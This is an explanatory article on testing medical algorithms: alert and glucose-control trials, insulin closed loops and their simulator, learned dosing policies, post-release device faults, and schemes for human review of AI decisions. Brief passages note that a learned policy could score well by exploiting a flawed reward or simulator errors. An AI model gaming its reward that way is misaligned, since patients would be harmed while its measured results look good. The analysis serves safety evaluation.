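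Later work suggests that the content of an alert matters. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* and found no reduction in deaths, though fewer patients got worse. In 2022, Wilson presented a trial with more than 5,000 patients in which the alerts concerned patients taking drugs that might damage the kidneys. Zoler reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that doctors stopped more of those drugs and that one subgroup of patients did better.

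### A favourable sepsis trial that depends on adjustment

The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. This alert, too, was a simple rule, which fired if a patient had two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the stepped-wedge design, in which all 45 wards began with silent alerts and every two months the alerts became visible on five more wards, in random order.

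Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports that 937 of 29,442 screened patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 unscreened patients (3.1%). After adjustment for the period and the ward, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening (interval 7% to 23%).

The two results differ because the screened patients mostly came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and were sicker. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, against 5.2% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems. Equal death rates in a sicker group are consistent with a benefit from screening, but the estimated size of that benefit depends on how well the statistical model accounts for the pandemic. The trial randomised the order in which wards started screening, but it could not randomise whether patients fell ill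 in 2019 or 2021, so this design brings back some of the confounding that randomisation is meant to remove.

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that hospitals should not change their systems because of this trial. It puts the benefit at one life per 1,000 patients, using the unadjusted difference of 0.1 percentage points, but that difference favours the unscreened group. The adjusted estimate is about one life per 206 patients. The critique is stronger on harm, since screened patients had more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can bring on, and more of them needed a machine to replace kidney function (4.5% against 3.6%). A modest benefit seems likely, but it is less certain than the p-value below 0.001 implies.

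The sepsis alert changed care more than the kidney alert had. Among patients who triggered it, the share given fluids within 12 hours rose from 6.8% to 14.4%. Hospitals using the sepsis alert had trained their staff, required them to acknowledge each alert and recommended what to do next, whereas the kidney alert offered no patient-specific advice. This may be why only the sepsis trial found a benefit, though the two trials differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

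### Better glucose, more deaths

A *surrogate outcome* is a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients, as time in range did in the iNCDSS trial. Surrogates make trials faster and smaller, but they mislead when a treatment improves the measurement while harming the patient in some other way.

The standard cautionary example is insulin in intensive care. The treatment followed a fixed protocol, but it had the same goal as a learned insulin policy. Critically ill patients often have high glucose, and those with the highest levels die more often. In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues tested tight glucose control, with a target of 80 to 110 mg/dL, in a randomised trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit. Deaths in intensive care fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. A second trial at the same hospital, in 1,200 medical patients, found fewer complications but no reduction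 in deaths. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* reports that professional bodies recommended tight control anyway and that many hospitals soon adopted it. *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008) found that two leading guidelines were based largely on one trial.

The NICE-SUGAR trial, reported in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009), randomised 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. For both groups, nurses and doctors adjusted an insulin drip by following an algorithm on a website.

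| | Tight control | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Target glucose | 81 to 108 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL or less |
| Average glucose | 115 mg/dL | 144 mg/dL |
| Average insulin per day | 50 units | 17 units |
| Patients with glucose of 40 mg/dL or less | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Deaths by day 28 | 22.3% | 20.8% |
| Deaths by day 90 | 27.5% | 24.9% |

Tight control worked as designed, but more patients died. Mortality at 90 days was 2.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 0.4 to 4.8), or about one extra death for every 38 patients. At 28 days, the difference could easily have been due to chance, so a trial with shorter follow-up would have missed it. A trial with only 75 patients in each group would also have missed it, because the same death rates would produce about 21 deaths under tight control and 19 in the other group, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

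A learned policy could make the same mistake. The glucose index behind RL-DITR's reward gives a reading of 115 mg/dL almost the maximum score of 1, and a reading of 144 about 0.7. The reward also penalises lows, but whether the penalty would outweigh the gain depends on how often the lows occur. An optimiser using this reward might well choose the treatment that killed more people in NICE-SUGAR, and the resulting policy would score very well on past records.

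Nobody knows why the extra patients died. Severe hypoglycaemia, the most obvious cause, seems unlikely to explain all the deaths. The tight-control group had 78 more deaths and 191 more patients with severe hypoglycaemia, so to account for every extra death it would have had to kill about two in five of those patients. Doctors recorded immediate ill effects in only 13 of the 206 patients in that group who had it. The excess deaths were mainly cardiovascular, so the insulin itself may have played a part. Finfer and colleagues wrote that a trial aimed at a risk factor tests a "complex strategy" whose effects may go well beyond that factor.

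The trial also addressed the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients, a problem that could not be resolved using the sepsis records. Doctors withheld or withdrew life support before more than 90% of the deaths, but did so about equally often in both groups and after a median of six days in each. Staff knew each patient's target, so randomisation alone didn't guarantee this balance. The similar figures make it unlikely that decisions to withdraw care produced the result.

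Later evidence has weakened the case that tight glucose control increases deaths, but it hasn't shown that tight control helps. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined the individual records of 14,171 patients from 20 trials. In hospital, 27.3% died under tight control and 26.8% under conventional control, a difference that chance could easily explain. Severe hypoglycaemia was more than three times as common with tight control, and no subgroup benefited. In a recent multicentre trial of patients who weren't fed through a vein early on, tight control made little difference to deaths or time in intensive care, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Tight versus liberal blood glucose control results in similar ICU outcomes*.

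How patients were fed may help explain why the trials disagree. Patients in NICE-SUGAR got most of their nutrition through the gut, whereas many in the earlier trials got theirs through a vein. If feeding is part of the reason, the effect of an insulin policy depends on how a hospital feeds its patients, and a good result at one hospital may not carry over to another.

This matters for AI because most AI trials resemble the 2001 study more than NICE-SUGAR. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published up to November 2023. Of these, 63% took place at a single centre, and just over half measured success by diagnostic performance. The median size was 359 patients. The main result was favourable in 81% of the trials, probably in part because some failures went unpublished, as the reviewers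 suspect, and in part because some outcomes are easy to improve. The review lists only two of the systems as using reinforcement learning.

### What a trial without accidents can rule out

Small trials often report that no patient was seriously harmed. If each patient's true risk of serious harm is p, the chance that no one is harmed among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 patients, 3/n is a good approximation of that risk.

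| Patients, none harmed | Highest plausible risk |
|---|---|
| 16 (RL-DITR trial) | 17% |
| 75 (iNCDSS group) | 4% |
| 359 (median AI trial, if every patient had used the system) | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

No patient in either insulin trial had severe hypoglycaemia, yet the RL-DITR result is compatible with a risk of one in six. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients if none has an event, or about 4,750 if one does.

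When a harm also occurs under ordinary care, a trial has to compare how often it happens in each group, which takes many more patients than detecting a harm that occurs only under the AI policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group. No dosing trial is likely to be that large, so hospitals will have to look for such harms after the policy is released.

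These figures assume that patients are independent, meaning that harm to one is unrelated to the risk to the next. This is reasonable for an unusual reaction to insulin but not for a software fault. If a hospital's laboratory sends glucose results in the wrong units, every patient there is at risk. For faults of that kind, a trial at three hospitals has a sample size of three, and even if it finds none, up to 63% of hospitals could have one.

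### When to stop

A trial that is going badly should stop early. The investigators usually can't judge whether it is going badly, because knowing the interim results could bias how they run the trial. An independent *data and safety monitoring board* therefore examines the results by group during the trial and can recommend stopping it.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a treatment does nothing and the board tests five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Boards therefore use much stricter thresholds for early looks. In NICE-SUGAR, the board looked after 1,500 and 4,000 patients, and the guideline for stopping was a difference in deaths of three standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 370 tests. The final difference was about 2.3 standard errors, so even the full results wouldn't have met the guideline. Waiting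 for stronger evidence exposed more patients to the harm of tight control, but a trial that ended on weaker evidence might not have changed practice.

The kidney trial set an easier threshold for harm (p of 0.005 or less) than for benefit (0.001 or less), which makes sense because mistakenly dropping a harmless alert does little damage. Its one formal interim analysis combined all six hospitals, so it could not have revealed a problem in two of them. A separate analysis might not have met the threshold for harm either, since the p-value for the main outcome in the non-teaching hospitals was 0.006 even at the end of the trial.

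Boards can also act on outcomes other than death. VISEP, a multicentre trial of tight glucose control in severe sepsis, ended early after 488 patients, with hypoglycaemia more common in the tight-control group. Hypoglycaemia appears within hours, and detecting a difference in its rate takes far fewer patients than detecting a difference in mortality. A trial of a dosing policy could also have a rule to pause the system after a single dangerous recommendation, because an error such as a tenfold overdose warrants investigation without a test of statistical significance.

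When a trial stops early for benefit, the published benefit tends to be too large, because a trial is most likely to cross the stopping threshold when chance has exaggerated the effect. Van den Berghe's 2001 trial stopped early for benefit, which may partly explain why later trials didn't reproduce its result.

### Trials in which the policy keeps learning

In the trials described so far, the policy stayed the same from the first patient to the last. Some newer trials let an algorithm revise the policy as results come in. They build on the *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises each decision instead of each person. HeartSteps, the physical-activity project, used this design.

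Oralytics, which Trella and colleagues described in 2025, applied the idea to toothbrushing in people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day for 70 days, before a participant's usual brushing time, an algorithm chose at random whether to send an encouraging message to the participant's phone, so each person was randomised 140 times. Sensors in the toothbrush then measured how well the participant brushed. Once a week the algorithm used everyone's data to update the probability of sending a message in each situation, so messages became more frequent where they seemed to work.

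The designers kept the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80% at every decision. The algorithm therefore had to keep trying both options however confident it became, and over 140 decisions each person could expect at least 28 messages and 28 occasions without one. The design also solves two problems that weaken estimates from past records. Each option always has at least a 20% chance, which guarantees overlap, and the computer stores the exact probability of every choice, so researchers don't have to estimate it. Importance weights over a whole course would still become enormous after 140 decisions, so researchers mostly estimate the effect of a message on the next brushing session.

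Such algorithms learn by trying options that may be worse, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that with people they can do this only as far as it doesn't harm them, burden them or drive them away. Someone who gets too many badly timed messages may delete the app, which ends the learning for that person. The reward in Oralytics therefore included a penalty for messages likely to wear people out. Data from earlier participants are of limited help, because people differ and both technology and habits change within a few years. The paper therefore recommends a cycle in which the algorithm learns during a deployment, and researchers then analyse the data and redesign the algorithm for the next one.

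Because the policy learns from everyone's data, one participant's brushing affects the messages that others receive later. The participants are therefore not independent, and the standard formulas for confidence intervals can be wrong. The trial compares moments with and without a message, and all the participants have the app. To find out whether the app prevents dental disease, researchers would need a group without it.

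A sepsis program could not work under the same rules, because a minimum probability of 20% would require it to give one patient in five a vasopressor dose despite good reason to think another dose was better. Randomising decisions is easier to defend when the options are similar and doctors disagree about which is better, as with 10 or 11 units of insulin for a stable patient. But one extra unit has a small effect, so a trial would need very many decisions to measure it.

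## Automatic insulin delivery, from simulated patients to home use

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a closed-loop insulin system at home. Most of these systems use dosing algorithms designed by engineers, not learned policies. The algorithms went through simulation and then trials with less and less supervision before reaching home use. Learned versions have now begun the same sequence of tests.

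### The closed loop and its limits

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes, and sends the reading to a control algorithm on a pump or phone. The algorithm computes a dose, the pump delivers it, and the next reading reflects the result. Most current systems are *hybrid*. They adjust the steady background supply of insulin automatically, but the user must announce meals so the pump can give a larger dose, called a *bolus*. In a fully closed loop, the user doesn't have to announce meals.

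Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for a meal dose:

dose = carbohydrate / C + (glucose − target) / F − insulin on board

Here C is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and F is how far one unit lowers glucose. Insulin on board is an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still working. Suppose C is 10 g and F is 40 mg/dL, and someone with a glucose of 160 mg/dL, a target of 120 mg/dL and 1 unit of insulin on board eats 60 g of carbohydrate. They need 6 units for the carbohydrate plus 1 to bring their glucose down to the target, minus the 1 still working, which makes 6 units.

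Many systems use *model predictive control*, in which the algorithm forecasts glucose over the next few hours for different doses, picks the dose with the best forecast, and repeats this at the next reading. Vivera, a fully closed loop that the pump maker MiniMed is developing, detects unannounced meals and gives the largest dose that keeps a four-hour forecast above the target, according to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026).

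Designers add limits that apply whatever dose the algorithm computes. The simplest is a cap on each dose, but they also need to cap the total over several hours, because repeated small doses can add up to an overdose. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 300 when the glucose of the person above is really 100. The formula computes a correction of 4.5 units, a potentially fatal overdose. With a cap of 1 unit per dose, the pump delivers 1 unit. Five minutes later the sensor still reads 300, so the formula computes the remaining 3.5 units and the pump delivers 1 more. After 20 minutes it has delivered all 4.5 units.

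A second limit suspends delivery when glucose is falling. The pump can't take insulin back, and each dose works for hours, so the algorithm has to stop delivery as soon as it forecasts a low. A long suspension is also dangerous, because pumps supply only fast-acting insulin, and several hours without any can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial by Jacobs and colleagues in which a neural network made the forecast for this safety layer. This is a fairly safe use of a learned model, because if it can only withhold insulin, its errors can't cause an overdose.

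If the sensor's signal is lost, the pump switches to a fixed background rate set in advance. Ordinary pumps work this way, so the risks are familiar, though the rate may be too high for someone who has just exercised.

Such limits can take effect in routine use as well as in emergencies. In the PEPPER trial of a mealtime dose adviser, also covered in the same review, safety limits constrained about 5% of the recommended doses for a typical participant.

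### A simulator in place of animal tests

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the simulator that most developers use to test these algorithms. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version, which had 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). Each patient is a set of values for the 26 adjustable parameters in a system of equations. The equations model how food moves through the stomach and gut into the blood, and how insulin moves from under the skin to the liver and tissues. They also calculate how much glucose the liver releases, the brain and muscles use, and the kidneys excrete.

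The simulator also imitates the equipment. The virtual sensor's readings are delayed and contain calibration errors and random noise, and the virtual pump delivers insulin in small, discrete amounts. A tester chooses the meals and connects a control algorithm, which then has to respond to the glucose changes caused by its own doses.

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop algorithms. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that 300 varied virtual patients would represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals, and would let developers test an algorithm's limits more thoroughly. In April the FDA approved a human trial based solely on simulations. The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months.

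The simulator replaced only animal testing. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and that simulation is meant to test extreme situations and rule out poor algorithms.

### What the virtual patients leave out

The most serious gap in the 2008 version was in how it modelled low glucose. Insulin's effect becomes stronger once glucose falls below a certain level, but the original equations didn't include this, as Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. The equations also left out glucagon, a hormone that helps correct lows by making the liver release glucose. These omissions have opposite effects, but on balance the simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. For about five years, therefore,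 the standard test understated the risk of an algorithm causing hypoglycaemia, the most immediately dangerous mistake it can make.

The 2013 version added both effects. Its designers checked the change in insulin's effect against data from 32 people with type 1 diabetes in whom researchers had deliberately lowered glucose to 50 mg/dL. By 2013, 32 academic groups had used the old version. When the designers created that version's virtual patients in 2008, their only reliable data on how the parameters vary came from adults without diabetes, so they kept that variation and shifted the averages to represent people with type 1 diabetes.

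The early versions also did not account for the time of day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner until the 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. An algorithm that gave too much insulin in the evening could have passed tests on the earlier versions.

*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the simulator does not model physical activity. Exercise changes how strongly insulin works, and Close Concerns reports that Rayhan Lal of Stanford University, who has type 1 diabetes, considers it the greatest remaining challenge for fully closed loops. Other research groups have built simulators that include exercise.

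Human behaviour is harder to represent. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* that simulated trials generally leave out dosing errors, other medicines and whether people follow their treatment. Testers can add specific mistakes and faults. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and wrong carbohydrate estimates among the events that developers can simulate. Simulation is the only stage where testers can repeat a rare and dangerous fault thousands of times without hurting anyone, but they can only test the faults they think to include.

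### Policies that learned on virtual patients

Simulators can also be used to train a policy, because a program can make mistakes on virtual patients without harming anyone. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues built a program that recommends mealtime insulin doses. It learned by trial and error on an average virtual patient, then adapted to each of 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents. Time in range rose from 74.1% with the standard formula to 80.9% in the adults, and from 54.9% to 61.6% in the adolescents, with less hypoglycaemia.

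Unlike RL-DITR's reward, this one penalised readings below 70 mg/dL more heavily than moderately high ones. But it penalised a reading of 69 as heavily as one of 31.

The policy multiplied each of the three terms in the dose formula by a number between 0.2 and 2. For the 60 g meal above, where the standard formula gives 6 units, it could therefore choose any dose from zero to almost 14 units. The extra insulin in the largest dose, compared with the standard one, would be enough to lower glucose by about 310 mg/dL. A range that wide is harmless in a simulator, but a trial in people would need much tighter limits. Zhu and colleagues recommended more advanced constraints for clinical use.

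In 2023 Emerson, Guy and McConville applied offline learning to the same problem in *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control in people with type 1 diabetes*. Their programs learned from a fixed set of simulated records. The best raised time in range to 65.3%, from 61.6% with the strongest comparison method, without increasing lows. Because the patients were virtual, the researchers could test the finished policies on them directly and avoid the uncertainty of off-policy evaluation. More recent work has often stopped at the same stage. For example, *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a dose adviser for people who inject insulin, tested only in simulation.

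All of these results come from policies trained and tested on simulated patients. As with RL-DITR's patient model, a policy could score well by exploiting an error in the simulator, such as the missing effect of insulin at low glucose. The Virginia and Padova equations are at least based on physiology, though.

### Withdrawing supervision step by step

After simulation, developers usually test a closed loop on people in a hotel, where staff can treat low blood sugar immediately. Participants then use it at home while staff monitor them remotely, and later trials come closer to ordinary use. A group at the University of Virginia has taken several systems through some of these stages. Its experimental fully closed loop, AIDANET, combines a phone app with a commercial sensor and pump.

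| Study | Setting | Participants | Time on the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (2024) | Hotel | 15 | 20 hours |
| AIDANET pilot (2025) | Home | 6 | 7 days |
| FCL@Home (AIDANET) | Hotel, then home | 34 | 5 days, then a week at home |
| AIDANET with reinforcement learning | Hotel, then home | 16 planned | 18 hours, then 7 days |
| AIDANET AI | Mostly home | 50 planned | 4 weeks |

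In the AIDANET pilot, six adults spent 66.4% of the time in range, compared with 63.3% during a week of their usual care, according to *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). They spent 1.6% of the time below range, compared with 0.9% during usual care. Six people are too few to show whether either difference was real.

FCL@Home compared a week of fully closed-loop use with a week on participants' usual hybrid systems. Close Concerns reports that average glucose met a noninferiority margin of 10 mg/dL even though participants announced no meals. Average glucose is a weak measure of safety because highs and lows cancel out, so a system that caused more of both could still meet the margin. Glucose control was better overnight and about the same by day.

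Developers can also reduce the user's input in steps. In a feasibility study of Vivera, 14 adults announced every meal for three weeks, then none for three weeks, and then only the meals they chose to. Time in range was 83% in the first period, 74% in the second and 78% in the third, with no severe hypoglycaemia. Participants spent on average about two fewer hours a day in range when they stopped announcing meals, although their results improved over those three weeks.

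### A network that copied an existing controller

The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas used a neural network to set insulin doses, but the network was trained to give the same doses as the Virginia group's existing model predictive controller when given the same inputs. The training data came from running that controller for about 4.5 million simulated days.

In the trial, 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used each version for 20 hours in a hotel, in random order, and followed their daily routines as closely as they could. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that they spent 86% of the time in range and 1.9% below it with the network, compared with 87% and 1.8% with the original. The network needed a sixth of the original's computation, so it would suit the small processor in a pump.

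The trial was too small and too short to formally establish that the network was noninferior. Running both versions in the background on the same inputs gave better evidence. Their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, or about 0.7 units a day, which is less than 2% of the daily insulin a typical virtual adult in the 2009 simulator needs.

Copying a tested controller is a smaller step than learning a new policy because the controller's own dose is the right answer for every input. Developers can generate as many situations as they like, run the original controller on them and measure the network's error directly, without having to estimate what would have happened to patients under different doses. If the copy is close enough, the original's safety record also applies to it, as do any faults. iNCDSS also learned by imitation, but its developers had only the doses that doctors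 had already prescribed and couldn't ask the same doctors about millions of new cases.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such reference, because it is useful only if it departs from the existing controller.

Copying still has risks, because a small average error can hide a large one in an unusual situation. The AIDANET pilot used a copy that took up 11 kilobytes. In a retrospective check, 99% of its small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If a controller doses every five minutes, however, the other 1% amounts to about three doses a day, so testers also need to know how large the biggest differences are. Copying alone also doesn't improve treatment. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia centre, hopes that networks will later learn from the people who wear them. Once they do, comparing them with the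 original controller will no longer be enough to show that they are safe.

### A meal dose trained by reinforcement learning

The Virginia group's next trial added such a component, called BPS_RL, to AIDANET. Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it, so a system that waits for clear evidence of a meal will dose too late. AIDANET therefore gives insulin early, when it detects a glucose pattern that resembles a meal. If the pattern has another cause, the user gets insulin without food, and the rest of the algorithm can only reduce later doses. BPS_RL uses reinforcement learning for this early dose, or *bolus priming*.

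Simulation helped the group obtain FDA approval, according to the University of Virginia's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025). Sixteen adults were to use ordinary AIDANET at home for a week, then stay in a hotel and use it for 18 hours with the new component and 18 hours without it, in random order. They would then use the new version at home for a week under remote monitoring.

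ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes the protections that remained during the home week. Every participant needed a companion who knew how to handle severe hypoglycaemia and either lived with them or could reach them within about 30 minutes. The trial excluded anyone who had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the past year. All participants had already used an automatic system.

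Only the hotel stay provides a randomised comparison, and 18 hours covers about three meals on each version. In the home weeks, everyone used ordinary AIDANET first and the new version later, so a difference between those weeks could come from practice with the system or a change in routine.

The group planned to finish the trial in July 2025, but no results appear to have been published by December 2026. The October 2026 review of AI-assisted insulin systems, which searched for trials up to July, includes the Neural-Net trial and the AIDANET pilot but not this one.

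A longer study, AIDANET AI, also tests AI bolus priming. AI Analytics' *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 50 participants, who spend two weeks on a hybrid system, two on AIDANET and four on the AI version. UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, written for volunteers, estimates about nine weeks and 12 study visits, most of them by phone or video. The planned completion date is April 2027. Neither of the two trials has reported results, so there is no published evidence from people yet on whether adding this reinforcement-learning component improves the controller.

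### Large trials of designed algorithms

The largest trials have tested algorithms that engineers designed. In 2022 Russell, Beck and colleagues published a 13-week trial of the bionic pancreas in 326 people with type 1 diabetes. The device needs only the user's weight to start and then adjusts its doses to that person's glucose readings. Instead of counting carbohydrates, users report whether a meal is their usual size, larger or smaller. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with standard care. The device adapts to its user through rules that its designers wrote, not through a policy learned from past patients.

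The 219 people with the device had about ten episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, and the 107 without it had three. The rate per person was higher with the device, but chance could easily explain the difference.

In 2025 Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues reported a trial of another designed algorithm, Control-IQ+, in 319 people with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with automatic delivery and by 0.3 points in the comparison group. Control-IQ+ was developed from Control-IQ, which grew out of earlier work at the University of Virginia.

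Dose advice can also produce large gains. In a 2026 trial of an algorithm that gave weekly advice, time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%, while it rose from 50.2% to 55.3% in the comparison group. People still took the doses themselves, so this wasn't a closed loop. Because weekly advice allows more adjustments than occasional clinic visits, the gain doesn't by itself show that the algorithm chose better doses than a doctor would have.

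Two smaller studies suggest that frequent dose adjustment is very important. The October 2026 review describes a trial by Nayak and colleagues of a voice assistant that used AI for conversation but adjusted people's daily insulin by fixed rules that clinicians had approved. Its users averaged 7.3 adjustments in eight weeks and 81% reached their glucose goal, compared with 1.6 adjustments and 25% under standard care. The other study, which Close Concerns reports, was a trial in 16 people with type 2 diabetes that briefly used a closed loop to find the right dose for daily injections. Time in range rose by about 20 points during closed-loop use, but a comparison group whose doses were adjusted using continuous sensor readings did about as well once both groups were on injections.

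By contrast, PEPPER and ABC4D, two advisers that adapted mealtime doses by comparing each meal with earlier ones, did not significantly improve time in range over standard calculators. People accepted 79% of ABC4D's meal doses, compared with 94% of the ordinary calculator's, and this lower acceptance may have reduced any benefit.

### Faults found after release

Some failures appeared only after these systems were in wide use. In 2024 the FDA announced a recall of version 2.7 of Tandem's iPhone app for the t:slim X2 pump, which runs Control-IQ. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until it shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA counted 224 injuries and no deaths. The dosing algorithm worked as designed, and its earlier trials could not have found a fault introduced in a later version of the app. Such faults are one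 reason regulators have rules for changing approved software.

In late 2023 Insulet corrected a fault in the Android app for its Omnipod 5 pump. The app could ignore a decimal point typed before the first digit, so a user who entered .5 units could receive 5. A maximum-dose limit would catch this error only if it were set below 5 units, which is a normal dose for a meal.

A sensor fault can also make a safety limit dangerous. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods, and that the fault might be linked to seven deaths and more than 700 serious injuries or other adverse events worldwide. Some people use these sensors with automatic pumps, and others use them to choose their own doses. In a closed loop, a falsely low reading makes the pump suspend insulin, so the rule that protects against hypoglycaemia would increase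 the user's risk of ketoacidosis.

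## Giving a system authority to act and watching it after release

A closed-loop pump has to act every few minutes, but most medical decisions leave time for a person to check them, so a hospital or regulator can give a system authority in parts. Clinicians may approve every decision before it takes effect, or approve only a first batch and let the system act alone if that goes well. In an *audit*, the system acts alone and clinicians later check a sample of its decisions. Under *alerts by exception*, the system acts alone on cases it classes as routine and refers the others to a clinician.

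### How much each arrangement protects

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, one in 1,000 is a dangerous error, and a clinician who looks at an error recognises it 80% of the time. Suppose also that, under alerts by exception, the system refers half of the cases it would get dangerously wrong. On average, the ten errors would turn out as follows.

| Arrangement | Errors stopped in time | Errors that reach patients | Chance that clinicians discover at least one |
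|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | 8 | 2 | Over 99% |
| Approval of the first 250 only | 0.2 | 9.8 | 18% |
| Later audit of a 10% sample | 0 | 10 | 55% |
| Alerts by exception | 4 | 6 | 98% |

The chance that the first 250 decisions contain at least one such error is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. The reviewer may overlook it, so the chance of discovering one is only 18%. A system with this fault would usually produce a first batch without any such errors. As with patients in a trial, it would take about 3,000 decisions to be 95% sure of including one. A batch of 250 is much better at exposing frequent faults, since an error that affects one decision in 50 would almost certainly appear in it.

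An audit continues for as long as the system runs, so it can also catch faults that later updates introduce, but it cannot undo the errors it finds. It is also slow, because each error has an 8% chance of being sampled and recognised. On average, the first error it discovers would be the 12th or 13th to occur.

The figures for alerts by exception depend heavily on the assumption that the system refers half of the dangerous cases. A system often errs because it has misjudged the patient, and the same misjudgement may lead it to class the case as routine. If it refers none of the dangerous cases, clinicians won't stop or discover any errors. The referred cases can't reveal this problem, so a hospital also needs to audit a sample of the cases the system didn't refer.

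### A voice assistant with clinicians' dosing rules

Clinicians can hand over daily decisions to a system but keep control of the rules it follows. Nayak and colleagues' voice assistant for insulin used AI for conversation but followed clinicians' fixed dosing rules. *Voice-based conversational artificial intelligence may improve insulin management for diabetes* (Nedaie and Chan, 2024) summarises the trial, which ran at four Stanford clinics in 2021 and 2022 and was published in 2023. Sixteen adults with type 2 diabetes used the Alexa-based software at home to adjust a once-daily dose of basal (long-acting) insulin, and 16 others relied on their clinicians as usual.

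Half of the people with the assistant reached their optimal dose within 15 days, while fewer than half of the comparison group reached theirs in the full eight weeks. Adherence to insulin was also 33 percentage points higher with the assistant, which may explain part of the improvement in glucose.

The trial recorded no adverse events, but 16 users are too few to rule out even a fairly common harm. The fixed rule is better evidence of safety because clinicians can read it and work out the dose it would give at any glucose level. The conversation adds a risk that even a sound rule can't remove, because the software could record 150 when a patient says 115 and then apply the rule to the wrong number.

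### Utah's phased handover of prescription renewals

Utah is testing a plan to give an AI system more authority than this. Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, applied to renew prescriptions under a state programme that temporarily waives particular rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, allows the chatbot to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The original list had 192 drugs, including blood thinners and tablets for diabetes, depression and high blood pressure. The company left out all injectable drugs for safety, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program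 in Utah*, so the chatbot cannot renew insulin.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label, and the system checks the label against Surescripts, a network that shares prescription data. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. It approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

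| Phase | Patients | Physician review in the signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Under the assumptions above, with a 10% audit in the third phase, physicians would review 2,125 of the first 10,000 renewals. They would have an 82% chance of finding at least one of the ten dangerous errors, but on average would stop only 0.2 of them before the patient got the drug. The chatbot's own referrals might stop more.

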